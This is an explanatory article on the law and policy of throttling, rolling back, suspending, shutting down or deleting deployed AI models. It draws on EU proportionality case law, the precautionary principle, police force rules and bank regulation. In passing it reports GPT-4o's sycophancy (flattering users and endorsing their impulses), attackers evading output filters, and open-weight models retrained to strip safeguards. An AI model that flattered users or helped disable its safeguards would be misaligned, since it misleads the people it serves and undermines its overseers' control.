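# Legal limits on shutting down, restricting or altering AI systems in use

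## What can be done to an AI system already in use?

An AI system in use is a trained model together with the software and machines people use to reach it. An *intervention* is a measure that a developer or a public authority imposes on such a system while people are using it, such as slowing it down, removing one of its functions, replacing it with an older version or switching it off. Developers intervene because a fault shows up only after release, because somebody misuses the system, or because they want to retire an old model. Governments have started to intervene as well. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut foreign nationals off from two of them.

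Such measures raise legal questions mainly because people come to depend on the systems. In *Deployment corrections*, a study of how developers could respond when a released model turns out to be dangerous, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) expected this dependence to grow as more people used a model and gave it more sensitive work. Their examples of early shutdowns include Microsoft's chatbot Tay, withdrawn after 16 hours, and Meta's science model Galactica, withdrawn after three days. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and shops had used for a year would be harder, because nobody had yet built much on Tay or Galactica.

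### From throttling to deletion

Many people use a *hosted model*, which runs on servers its provider controls. When a user sends a request, software on those servers checks the user's account, adds the provider's standing instructions (the "system prompt") and passes the text to the model. The model computes an answer from its *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Other software may inspect the answer, or carry out an action such as a web search, before the user receives anything. Most measures interfere at one point in this process, and that point largely determines how fast the measure works and how easily the provider can reverse it.

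*Throttling* caps how much the system does: the requests it accepts per hour, the number of users, or the computing power behind it. The cap takes effect at the next request and ends when the provider lifts it. It can still make some uses of the system impractical. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose hourly limit caused automated agents to stall a few minutes into every hour. Raising the limit makes the agents practical for the first time. When the company restores the old limit, they stall again, although the model itself hasn't changed.

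*Suspending an account* means refusing one user's credentials while other users keep their access. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* describes OpenAI's rules on requests for child sexual abuse material, under which the company signs the user out and emails them the reason for the suspension and its length. An appeal does not by itself restore access. The provider can quickly readmit a user, but until it does, the user may be unable to reach anything kept in the account. In November 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT published *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения*, which collects complaints from blocked ChatGPT subscribers. They said that they had lost their conversations, notes and stored memory, and that OpenAI had rejected some appeals within minutes. The complaints are unverified, and OpenAI had not disclosed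 how many people the blocks affected.

*Disabling a function* leaves the model running but takes away something it can do, such as browsing the web, operating other programs or working through many steps without human approval. If the function is part of the software around the model, the provider can quickly switch it off and on again. *Adding a filter* means running a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks some of them, such as computer code that looks like malware. A provider can tighten or remove an existing filter quickly, but building a new one takes longer. Filters also block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers get round a company's filters faster than it can repair them, and the company ends up withdrawing the whole model.

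*Rollback* replaces the current version with an earlier one. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT's model GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly softened the behaviour. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable while they moved the traffic. A provider can undo a rollback as long as it keeps both versions, but rolling back also restores the older version's faults.

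*Weight modification* alters the model itself, usually through further training. In the method OpenAI describes, the model produces answers to a prompt, the developer scores them, and the training process adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is slower than changing a setting, since the developer has to prepare the training, run it and test the result. The effects are also hard to control precisely. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had looked beneficial individually may together have made GPT-4o flatter users. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such training may only steer a model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability. To reverse the change reliably, the developer needs a saved copy of the old weights.

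*Suspension* stops a whole model from answering anyone, or anyone in a given group, while the provider keeps the weights and expects to resume. Stopping and restarting a model are technically simple, but getting permission to restart may take much longer. Claude Fable 5, one of the two models in the June 2026 order, came back after nineteen days, most of which Anthropic and the government spent negotiating.

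*Shutdown* ends the service with no planned return, whether by taking the model off the market or by cutting power to the machines that run it. Providers regularly shut down old versions. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the date it would remove the original GPT-5 family from its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model. After a retirement date, such calls fail or, with some Google models, go to a newer model with different behavior and pricing. The provider can revive a retired model if it has kept the weights.

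*Deletion* erases the weights and every backup. Confirming that no copy survives may take much longer than erasing the files. Deletion is the only measure that can't be reversed, because training again from the start costs the full price and produces a somewhat different model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the federal government order shutdowns, but only of systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would require a company under an emergency order to preserve the weights, so the system could be restored even after a complete shutdown.

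### Intensity, duration and scope

That order of severity is rough. A ten-minute total shutdown at night may hurt nobody, while a year-long throttle can ruin a business. Three things matter separately: how much of the system's function a measure removes (*intensity*), how long it lasts (*duration*), and which users, places and functions it affects (*scope*).

Suppose an online shop uses a customer-service agent, built on a hosted model, to answer questions, track parcels and pay refunds. After an update to the model, the agent starts paying some refunds twice. The shop and the model's provider have several options between them.

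| Measure | Intensity | Duration | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the conversation in which the error appears | Total | Minutes | One customer |
| Disable refunds until someone finds the cause | One function of three | Open-ended | All the shop's customers |
| Roll the model back to the version before the update | Slight for most users | Until a corrected update | Every business using the model |
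| Suspend the shop's account with the provider | Total | Days, pending a review | One shop and its customers |

Disabling refunds leaves two of the three functions working, but it has no end date and affects every customer, including people who contacted the shop only to get their money back and have no use for the other functions. Halting a single conversation stops the agent completely, but only in that conversation, so it has little effect overall. The rollback barely changes what the agent can do, but it also takes the update away from users such as a translation firm that pays no refunds and had been waiting for the improvement. Commercial products already offer choices of this kind. MuleSoft, which is owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or an entire company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build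 AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

A measure's scope in practice may differ from its scope on paper. The June 2026 order concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans (Siddiqui, 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*). According to Maldonado's opinion piece criticizing the order, *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, the company could not check nationality in real time. A provider can exempt only users it can distinguish from the rest. In the throttling case that O'Brien and colleagues imagine, the company can exempt emergency services and energy firms because it listed them in advance. In their case of the failing filters, the company considers the same exemption but rejects it because attackers might break into the exempted accounts.

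How long a measure lasts also depends on preparation, because someone has to decide what will end it. That may be a date, as in OpenAI's account suspensions, or a condition, such as a successful test of the repair. If neither is set, a temporary measure can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### Why a provider can stop a hosted model but not a downloaded one

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone can download them and run a copy. The copy then runs entirely on someone else's machine. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue against publishing the weights of the most capable models. They list what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer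 loses all these powers over that copy. The new holder can also retrain it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have trained further specifically to disable safeguards.

Some weaker tools remain. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down their own copies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this is a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but not to a determined person who has stored the file or finds it elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. The developer can also embed a watermark or fingerprint, which helps to trace copies and their descendants but does not stop anyone from using them. Both are harder to sustain in published models than in hosted ones, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight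 AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

The Chinese company DeepSeek offers its models both through its own servers and as downloads. In October 2026 its chat service and API became partly unavailable. *DeepSeek Down?*, published by International Business Times Australia, notes that such failures also disrupt companies that have built services on the API. Anyone running a downloaded DeepSeek model on their own computers did not need DeepSeek's servers.

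Control over a copy of a model therefore depends on who controls the machine it runs on. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can stop its own copy at will. A closed model may also have more than one host. TecAdmin notes that Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for the Claude models they offer, so control of a closed model can be divided among several companies. A legal order to the developer of an open-weight model can end further publication and close the developer's own hosted service, but to stop the copies run by others, an authority would have to find and reach each operator, many of them abroad. Maldonado concludes that the meaningful time to intervene in such models is before publication.

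### Who bears the effects

A developer that intervenes loses revenue and reputation, and may lose customers to a rival that does not. O'Brien and colleagues worry that these losses will deter companies from acting when they should.

Businesses that build on the model have less control and sometimes more to lose, since their own products may stop working. Even so, some companies now ask their AI vendors for a contractual means of stopping a system because they have no direct access to it, according to Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. Users may learn of an intervention only when the service fails.

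Shutting down an AI system can harm third parties, but leaving it alone can harm others. According to Maldonado, British lawmakers noted that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it went offline. A patient in such a hospital has no contract with Anthropic and no say in whether the model stays available. If somebody uses a hosted model to commit fraud, the victims have no say either, and the harm to them continues for as long as the model stays on.

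How many people a measure affects also depends on where in the supply chain it applies. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) trace that chain from chip makers through cloud companies and model developers to end users, and argue that interventions become blunter the further upstream they fall. Cutting power to a data centre stops every model running there, while disabling refunds in one shop's agent affects only that shop's refunds. A fallback can reduce the disruption at any level, and the Kill Switch bill lists moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version among the measures for regulators to consider.

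### Power, proper use and remedy

Suppose that the provider suspends the shop's account over the double refunds. A lawyer for the shop would ask whether the provider had the *power* to do so, which depends mostly on the contract. The lawyer would also ask whether the provider made *proper use* of that power. It may have acted without real evidence, skipped a notice that it owed, or gone further than the fault required. The last complaint is about proportionality, the requirement that a measure pursue a legitimate aim, help to achieve it, restrict no more than needed, and do no more harm than good. If the provider was in the wrong, the *remedy* could be an order to restore the account, a refund, damages, or nothing.

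The same questions apply to governments, with a statute in place of the contract, and a government may have the power to act and still use it improperly. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found at least a facially plausible basis for the June 2026 order in US export-control rules, though the government had not made its legal basis public. Maldonado objects mainly to how officials used the power, because they presented their evidence orally and published no standard for what had triggered the order or what would end it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) finds the wider debate about "kill switches" unclear on who may use one, what it shuts off and when its use is justified.

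The Kill Switch bill, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order after determining that one of a defined set of incidents has occurred. The company, not the government, would carry out the order, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The action ordered would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill provides no such route for the businesses and users who depend on the system.

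How much a court can repair depends on what was done to the system. A court can order a provider to switch a suspended model back on. But if the provider has deleted the model's weights, or a shop's agent was off during the week before Christmas, the most a court can do is award money for the loss, if the law allows it.

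## When is an intervention proportionate?

European courts assess proportionality in four separate steps, called *legitimate aim*, *suitability*, *necessity* and *balance*. A measure that fails any step is unlawful. A measure is necessary only if no milder one would work equally well.

Suppose a consumer regulator orders a provider to suspend the shop whose agent pays some refunds twice. Stopping the losses is a legitimate aim, and the order is suitable because a suspended agent pays no refunds. It probably isn't necessary, because disabling refunds would end the double payments just as effectively and leave the agent's other functions running. A court that reached this conclusion could stop there without weighing the shop's losses.

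Feshti and Golemi, writing about how courts review the European Commission, describe necessity as a comparison among measures that serve the objective equally well but restrict people's interests to different degrees. A filter that catches most double refunds is milder than disabling an AI system's refund function, but it doesn't work as well, so it doesn't make disabling the function unnecessary. Whether catching the remaining double refunds justifies losing the function is a question of balance.

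### From Prussian police law to Fedesa

The proportionality test grew out of limits on the police. In 1882 the Prussian Higher Administrative Court struck down a Berlin police order that capped the height of buildings near a monument on the Kreuzberg hill. The court held that the general police power allowed the police to prevent dangers but not to protect views of the monument. German administrative courts went on to require that police measures go no further than the danger demanded. Modern rules on police force put this idea into practice through ranked lists of measures. After the Second World War the Federal Constitutional Court applied similar reasoning to legislation. In 1958 it struck down a Bavarian law that let officials refuse a licence for a new pharmacy where existing ones met the demand, because milder rules could protect public health.

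Proportionality became important in reviewing European Community rules from 1970 onwards, according to the encyclopedia entry *Principle of Proportionality* (Max-EuP 2012), and by 1989 the Court of Justice treated it as a general principle of Community law. Later judgments repeat the formula from *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), a case lawyers call *Fedesa*. Under that formula, a ban on an economic activity is lawful only if it is appropriate and necessary for the legitimate objectives of the legislation. Where several measures are appropriate, the authority must choose the least onerous, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aims.

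The federation and several drug companies challenged a directive that banned five hormones in livestock farming. They argued that the ban was unenforceable and would create a dangerous black market, that information would calm consumers just as well, and that traders would lose a great deal of money. The Court of Justice rejected all three arguments. It found that inspectors could check compliance in ways other than testing the meat. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, could reasonably think that labels would not remove the trade barriers that differing national rules had created. The Court also held that the objectives were important enough to justify "even substantial negative financial consequences for certain traders".

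Because the treaty gave the Council wide discretion over farm policy, the court asked only whether the ban was "manifestly inappropriate", not which measure was best. A court that applies the proportionality test this way will overturn only plain mistakes, even though the test sounds strict.

### Similar questions in American law

American courts have no general proportionality test. In constitutional cases they first identify the right at stake, which largely determines how strictly they review the measure. Under *strict scrutiny*, which applies, for example, to most laws that single out speech for its content, the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored measure. *Intermediate scrutiny* requires an important interest and a measure substantially related to it. Under *rational-basis review*, which covers ordinary economic regulation, almost any reasonable link to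 a legitimate interest is enough. A ban on hormones would normally face only rational-basis review, and the court would not separately ask whether a milder measure would do.

Some American rules weigh burdens against benefits. The Eighth Amendment, for example, forbids grossly disproportionate fines. But in a 2008 case on gun rights, Justice Stephen Breyer proposed openly weighing interests in his dissent, and the majority rejected the approach.

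Much of what Europeans discuss under necessity and balance arises in the United States under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" agency decisions. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned a regulator's decision to drop a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags. The regulator had concluded that automatic belts would achieve little, but had never considered requiring airbags alone. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Court held that the EPA had acted unreasonably by deciding to regulate power-plant emissions without considering cost.

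An agency that shut down a model without considering a rollback could therefore lose in court under either system. A European court would fault the agency for not choosing the rollback, if that milder measure would have worked equally well. An American court reviewing for arbitrariness would fault it for not considering a rollback and explaining its choice, and the agency might then issue the same order again with better reasons.

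### A worked example

All the figures here are invented. A hosted model answers one million requests a day, each worth $1 to the person who sends it. After an update, one answer in a thousand contains a fault that costs somebody $200 on average, so the fault does $200,000 of harm a day. A proper repair will take ten days. Until then there are four options:

- A filter catches 80% of the faulty answers and wrongly blocks 2% of the sound ones.
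- The provider suspends a group of accounts that send 5% of the requests but receive 60% of the faulty answers, because their way of using the model tends to trigger the fault.
- A rollback removes the fault completely, but the older version is 10% less useful.
- A full shutdown stops every answer, good or bad.

| Measure | Harm prevented per day | Service lost per day | Net benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
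| Filter | $160,000 | $20,000 | $140,000 |
| Account suspension | $120,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Rollback | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Full shutdown | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | –$800,000 |

All four interventions are suitable. Shutdown fails the necessity test because the rollback prevents the same harm at a tenth of the cost. Suspension seems to fail too, since the filter prevents more harm and costs less. But the totals don't show how the cost is distributed. The filter costs everyone a little. Suspension takes the whole service from a few customers, one of which may be a hospital whose requests are worth far more than a dollar each, but it is milder than the filter for everyone else.

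The rollback prevents an extra $40,000 of harm a day and costs an extra $80,000, so a court that weighed dollar against dollar would prefer the filter. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), Teichmann links the Act's rules for high-risk systems to a principle from safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a provider must keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Paying $80,000 to avoid $40,000 of harm is perhaps not grossly disproportionate, so a regulator applying the principle might insist on the rollback. Teichmann adds that the Act contains no numeric thresholds for harms such as bias or intrusion on privacy, so a regulator could not fill in the table for those harms.

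Uncertainty can reverse the ranking. Suppose the engineers have just written the filter and think it equally likely to catch 80% or 20% of the faulty answers. On average it will catch half, which prevents $100,000 of harm and leaves a net benefit of $80,000. The rollback is now better, with a net benefit of $100,000. The filter is better only if the engineers expect it to catch more than 60% of the faulty answers on average.

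Now suppose the fault might also help somebody start an epidemic that would cost $1 trillion, and the chance of this is one in 10,000 for each day the model runs without restrictions. The expected loss is $100 million a day, which makes the ordinary harm almost negligible. If the filter catches 80% of the dangerous answers, it reduces that loss to $20 million. The rollback achieves the same reduction if the engineers are only 80% sure that the danger came with the update. Using both reduces the loss to $4 million, provided that they fail independently. A shutdown eliminates the expected loss from an epidemic and costs $1 million in lost service. It is now the best measure on balance, and it also passes the necessity step because no milder measure works equally well.

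That answer depends on the estimated probability. If the daily chance is one in a million, the filter and rollback together leave an expected loss of $40,000. A shutdown would remove that loss but cost about $880,000 more in lost service. The two approaches break even at a daily chance of about one in 45,000. Nobody can be that precise about the daily probability of an event that has never happened, so two careful officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

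### Comparing measures nobody has tested

When a fault first appears, a provider may not have even rough estimates of each measure's effect. A filter's success depends on requests that users haven't sent yet. O'Brien and colleagues warned that further training may leave a dangerous ability in place. Only shutting down a hosted model has a certain effect on its answers.

When it is uncertain how well milder measures would work, the result of the necessity step depends heavily on who has to prove what. If a milder measure counts only once somebody has shown that it works equally well, uncertainty alone will rule out most alternatives, and the authority can nearly always defend a shutdown. If the authority must instead show that every milder measure would fail, it may be unable to act against a serious danger in time.

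In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, expected the company to show that its alternative to a ban would work. Alpharma made bacitracin zinc, one of four antibiotics that the Council banned from animal feed in 1998. Farmers used them to make animals grow faster, but doctors needed the same drugs to treat people, and the Council feared that bacteria would become resistant and pass the resistance on to humans. Alpharma proposed replacing its product gradually instead. The court found that Alpharma had not shown how this would achieve the Council's objective, since experts regarded resistance as virtually irreversible.

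A drug manufacturer can run experiments on its own product, but a hospital that relies on a hosted model can't inspect the weights or test a filter on other customers' requests. The hospital would therefore bear the same burden with no means of meeting it, while the provider is better placed to do so. *Fact or Fiction* examines a later EU case on pesticides, C-616/17, which partly addresses this problem by linking precaution to a duty to ensure that authorities have enough information to assess a risk. For AI, that would mean requiring providers to test rollbacks and filters before a fault appears and to give authorities the results.

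A shutdown's effects outside the model are uncertain too, since users may move to a competing system with weaker safeguards. Alpharma argued similarly that without its additive, more animals would fall ill and farmers would treat them with antibiotics that matter more to human medicine. The court had evidence from Sweden, which had banned such additives in 1986. Animal health there had suffered for about three years, but farms then became more hygienic and total antibiotic use fell. The court conceded that countries with more intensive farming might fare worse, but it did not find the ban manifestly inappropriate.

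### Acting before the evidence is complete

European authorities usually respond to such uncertainty by applying the *precautionary principle*, under which they may act against a serious risk before science has settled whether the risk exists or how large it is. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* calls for precautionary action to be proportionate, non-discriminatory, transparent and coherent. The Court of Justice (1998) had already upheld an emergency ban on exports of British beef during the crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease".

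The leading judgment on the limits of the precautionary principle is the Court of First Instance's ruling in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council of the European Union* (2002). Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, one of the four banned antibiotics. The Council banned it although the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that Danish data did not justify a ban. According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, the court held that an authority needs no conclusive proof of a risk but may not act on "mere conjecture". It must first obtain a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow. If it departs from its experts' opinion, it must give reasons of at least the same scientific standard.

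Pfizer lost, although the court found fault with part of the procedure. Officials had discussed a new Danish study on live rats without a proper expert opinion on it. The court accepted this only because the officials already knew enough from other sources. No committee had given an opinion on bacitracin zinc, but the court let the Council reason from what scientists knew about the other antibiotics. A regulator might similarly want to infer the danger of one AI model from tests on others. Whether it could would depend on how alike the models were, since the court relied on evidence of a shared biological mechanism.

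The court weighed the competing interests only briefly in both cases. In *Pfizer* it asked only whether the Council had made a manifest error, and put public health ahead of economic interests. It also relied on two facts that might not hold in an AI case. Everyone agreed that farmers could produce meat without growth promoters, and four other antibiotics remained legal, so there was still an authorised substitute for nearly every kind of animal. In *Alpharma* the court also noted that the ban had allowed six months to use up stocks. A hospital that loses its only diagnostic model overnight has no substitute and no time to find one, and its interest in keeping the model is also one of public health.

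Critics object that precaution can justify almost anything. Majone (2002) argues that it tends to widen regulators' discretion, which they can use for legitimate public concerns but also for protectionism, and notes that the Commission itself acknowledges this danger. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that there are usually risks in both acting and not acting. Regulators could invoke the principle either to turn off a doubtful model or to keep it available to the hospital.

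*Judicial review of compliance with the precautionary principle from Paraquat to Blaise* replies that precaution is an inner limit on the discretion of EU institutions, so people can also invoke it against a measure that protects too little. Authorities also sometimes lose in court. In November 2002, in *Artegodan v Commission*, the Court of First Instance annulled decisions withdrawing several appetite suppressants, because the Commission lacked the power to make them and, in any case, no new scientific data supported them. Still, these limits mostly concern the evidence an authority must gather and the reasons it must give. Segnana finds that courts leave an authority much wider discretion once it has met those conditions. She defends this on the ground that elected institutions, not scientists, should decide which risks a society accepts. An authority with credible scientific evidence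 can therefore choose a severe measure with little risk that a court will overturn it, and Majone's objection remains strong on that point.

### Why provisional measures need review dates

A measure adopted because evidence is missing should change when the evidence arrives. The preamble to the antibiotics regulation, which Segnana quotes, called the ban "an interim protective measure" that the institutions could reconsider after further research. The Court of First Instance counted this in the ban's favour, noting that the regulation required the institutions to re-examine the ban.

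In practice the interim measure lasted. According to a Court of Justice of the European Union press notice, the court's president refused in 1999 to suspend the ban while the case was pending because he could not rule out the risk and its consequences might be very serious. The final judgment came in September 2002, nearly four years after the Council adopted the regulation. The EU never readmitted the four antibiotics as growth promoters, and in 2006 it ended the use of the others as well. That may have been good policy, but the duty to re-examine the ban would have helped little for a company waiting for it to end.

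An authority has little reason of its own to reconsider a measure, because other people bear the burden of it, while the authority will be blamed if it lifts the measure too early. A ban may also prevent the collection of evidence that would show whether it is justified. Alpharma complained that withdrawing its product would weaken a monitoring programme that it was helping to pay for, and the court replied that health came before the completion of research. A provider that shuts down a model likewise stops learning how the fault appears in ordinary use. Engineers can still test a saved copy, but somebody has to order the tests and set a date for the results.

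With the invented figures, such a date can add $180,000 to the expected net benefit. If the provider keeps the rollback in place for all ten days, the net benefit is $1 million. If it instead rolls back for one day, tests the new filter on stored requests, and switches to the filter only if it catches 80% of the faulty answers, the expected net benefit is $1.18 million. The provider gets this increase only if somebody acts on the test result after the first day.

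The review date should depend on how long a useful test takes, which may be a day for a filter and months for a suspected ability to help with biological weapons. Automatic expiry is harder to defend in the second case, because a delay in testing would put the model back in use. In that case, the authority could keep the measure in force past the review date, as long as it published the test findings so far and its reasons why a milder measure would still be inadequate.

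## How do other fields decide when to escalate and when to stop?

The proportionality test lets a court judge a shutdown afterwards, but an official who has to act quickly needs to know what to try first, how long to wait for a result and when to restore the service. Other fields answer these questions with an *escalation ladder*, a set of measures ordered by severity, with rules for moving up and down. The reason for moving up differs by field. Police escalate in response to physical danger, business regulators in response to disobedience, bank supervisors in response to a ratio in the accounts, and stock exchanges in response to prices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must first find that a medical device will probably injure someone.

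### Police use of force

Many American police departments have trained officers with a *use-of-force continuum*, a chart that matches levels of force to levels of resistance. A typical chart starts with the officer's presence, then moves to spoken commands, holds, weapons such as pepper spray or a Taser, and finally deadly force. The officer moves up the chart if the suspect resists more and comes back down when the resistance stops.

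American courts judge an officer's use of force by what a reasonable officer would have done in the circumstances as they appeared at the time, not by the chart. The Supreme Court set this test in *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, who was diabetic, had hurried out of a shop because the queue for orange juice was too long. An officer thought this suspicious and stopped the car he was in. Graham suffered a broken foot during the stop, and the police then learned that nothing had happened in the shop. Under the test, judges look in particular at the seriousness of the suspected crime, any immediate threat, and whether the suspect is resisting or fleeing. *When the Police Must Retreat* (Oliver, 2021) explains that deadly force has a stricter limit. Under *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), police may shoot a fleeing suspect only if they must do so to prevent the escape and have good reason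 to think he is a serious danger to others.

According to *The general principles of use of force in law enforcement*, course material from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, proportionality does not require officers to raise force in stages. It sets a maximum level of force that depends on the threat and the offence. Officers may therefore draw a firearm on a gunman without first trying pepper spray. They may not, however, shoot a fleeing, unarmed thief, even if everything milder has failed and the thief will get away. The European Court of Human Rights took this position in *Nachova v. Bulgaria* (2005), after military police had shot two unarmed conscripts who had absconded.

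Police use of force has no fixed time limit, but officers must stop as soon as the need has passed, for instance once the suspect is safely in custody. The American Law Institute's *ALI Use of Force Guidelines* (2017) also call for officers to give warnings whenever feasible and to actively try to avoid force altogether.

European law also takes preparation into account. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), British soldiers shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar, wrongly believing they were about to set off a bomb. The European Court accepted that the soldiers' belief was honest but found against the United Kingdom because of how the authorities had planned the operation. American law is less demanding, at least so far. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to consider the whole encounter and not only the moment of danger, but it left open whether an officer's own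 part in creating the danger counts against him. If AI regulators followed the European approach, an authority that had never asked providers to prepare a rollback would find it harder to argue that a shutdown was the only option left.

Oliver describes a way round the ceiling. If a man who has stolen food from a grocery store fights the officer trying to arrest him, the officer may shoot in self-defence, even if the officer could safely walk away. This is the rule in many states and in the Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal law. Oliver argues that the law should require the officer to retreat, because killing the man isn't needed to protect the officer and catching a grocery thief isn't important enough to justify it. The obvious objection is that suspects would escape by fighting, but Oliver thinks it more likely that police would adopt less lethal weapons once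 they could no longer fall back on deadly force.

A regulator could make the same mistake with an AI provider. Officials will be angry if the provider refuses to fix an agent that pays refunds twice, but the double payments do no more harm than before. The refusal may justify a fine, but by itself it doesn't justify taking the model away from everyone who uses it.

### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes that agencies regulate businesses through a pyramid of increasingly severe measures. The broad base is persuasion, where most cases should end. Above it come a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the tip, revocation. The regulator begins by cooperating, moves up if the firm does not comply and comes back down once it does, a strategy known as "tit for tat". The model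 sets no time limits for moving between steps. The mild steps are supposed to work because the firm knows about the severe ones.

According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020), the Australian Taxation Office's compliance model was one of the earliest "pure" applications of responsive regulation, but not every regulator that escalates is applying the theory. This makes the theory hard to test. In Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), Jeroen van der Heijden reports that he started from more than 1,000 journal articles citing the book and found only 30 that directly measured how well the approach performs, plus 35 with indirect observations.

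The most direct test gives the pyramid weak support. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked businesses how an enforcement agency had reacted to them at each stage of an investigation. They found little tit for tat. Where it did occur, there was slight evidence that it changed what firms did and none that it changed their attitudes. Parker and Nielsen also found that firms that thought the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission both strong and fair had better attitudes and managed compliance better, but only a minority of firms saw it as a responsive regulator. Part of the difficulty may lie in an agency's ordinary work. *Responsive regulation and enforcement pyramid between theory and evidence* draws on interviews with inspectors and legal advisers at one inspectorate and identifies several practical and legal obstacles to using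 the pyramid as intended.

Evidence from pollution control is more favourable to escalation itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency imposes high fines on repeat offenders and can label them "high priority violators". In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) modelled how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment under this system. They estimated that without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and fines would have to rise by 519% to hold damage constant. These estimates come from a model, not an actual repeal, and concern factories that deal with the same agency for years and can plan investments around what it is likely to do next.

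AI providers are in a similar position when a regulator wants incident reports on time or regular rollback tests. They will deal with that regulator again, and rising penalties give them a reason to improve. The upper steps are a problem because Ayres and Braithwaite's last two sanctions remove a firm's licence to operate, which for a model provider also cuts off its customers. Fines can rise with each refusal while a hospital that uses the model keeps its access.

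### Failing banks

Bank supervisors have much less freedom. A bank's capital is its assets minus its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. In 1991, after supervisors had let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, Congress required supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls to set levels. Section 1831o of title 12 of the U.S. Code divides banks into five categories by capital. Its purpose is to resolve their problems at the lowest long-term cost to the deposit insurance fund.

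Suppose a bank with $1 billion of assets and $45 million of capital loses money. The table uses the usual regulatory boundaries of 4%, 3% and 2% and ignores the risk-weighted ratios that also apply.

| Total loss | Capital as share of assets | Category | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | Adequately capitalised | No payout to owners that would leave the bank undercapitalised |
| $10 million | 3.5% | Undercapitalised | A recovery plan, generally within 45 days, and limits on growth |
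| $20 million | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalised | At least one stronger measure, such as a share sale, a merger or new directors |
| $30 million | 1.5% | Critically undercapitalised | A receiver within 90 days, unless officials justify another course |

The highest category, "well capitalised", covers banks whose capital significantly exceeds the minimum. Supervisors generally have 60 days to decide on a recovery plan, and they may accept one only if it rests on realistic assumptions and is likely to succeed. The capital ratio sets the minimum response, but supervisors can treat a bank as one category lower if they find it unsafe after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

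A receiver takes over a failed bank and winds it up or sells it. Under the 90-day rule, the supervisor can choose an alternative only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures the deposits, agrees, and the supervisor must document why the alternative is better. That decision lapses after 90 days, and a receiver must then take over unless the supervisor makes a new decision. If the bank's capital is still at the critical level on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it reached that level, the supervisor must appoint a receiver in almost every case. The exception requires, among other things, that the bank have positive net worth and be profitable or improving, and that the heads of both agencies certify that they do not expect it to fail.

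Here the severe measure is the default, and leniency expires unless officials keep giving reasons for it. An AI law could apply the same rule to a model suspected of being able to help with biological weapons, so that permission to keep it running would end unless somebody had evidence to justify it. For well-understood faults that do limited harm, the law could do the reverse and let the restriction lapse unless officials renew it.

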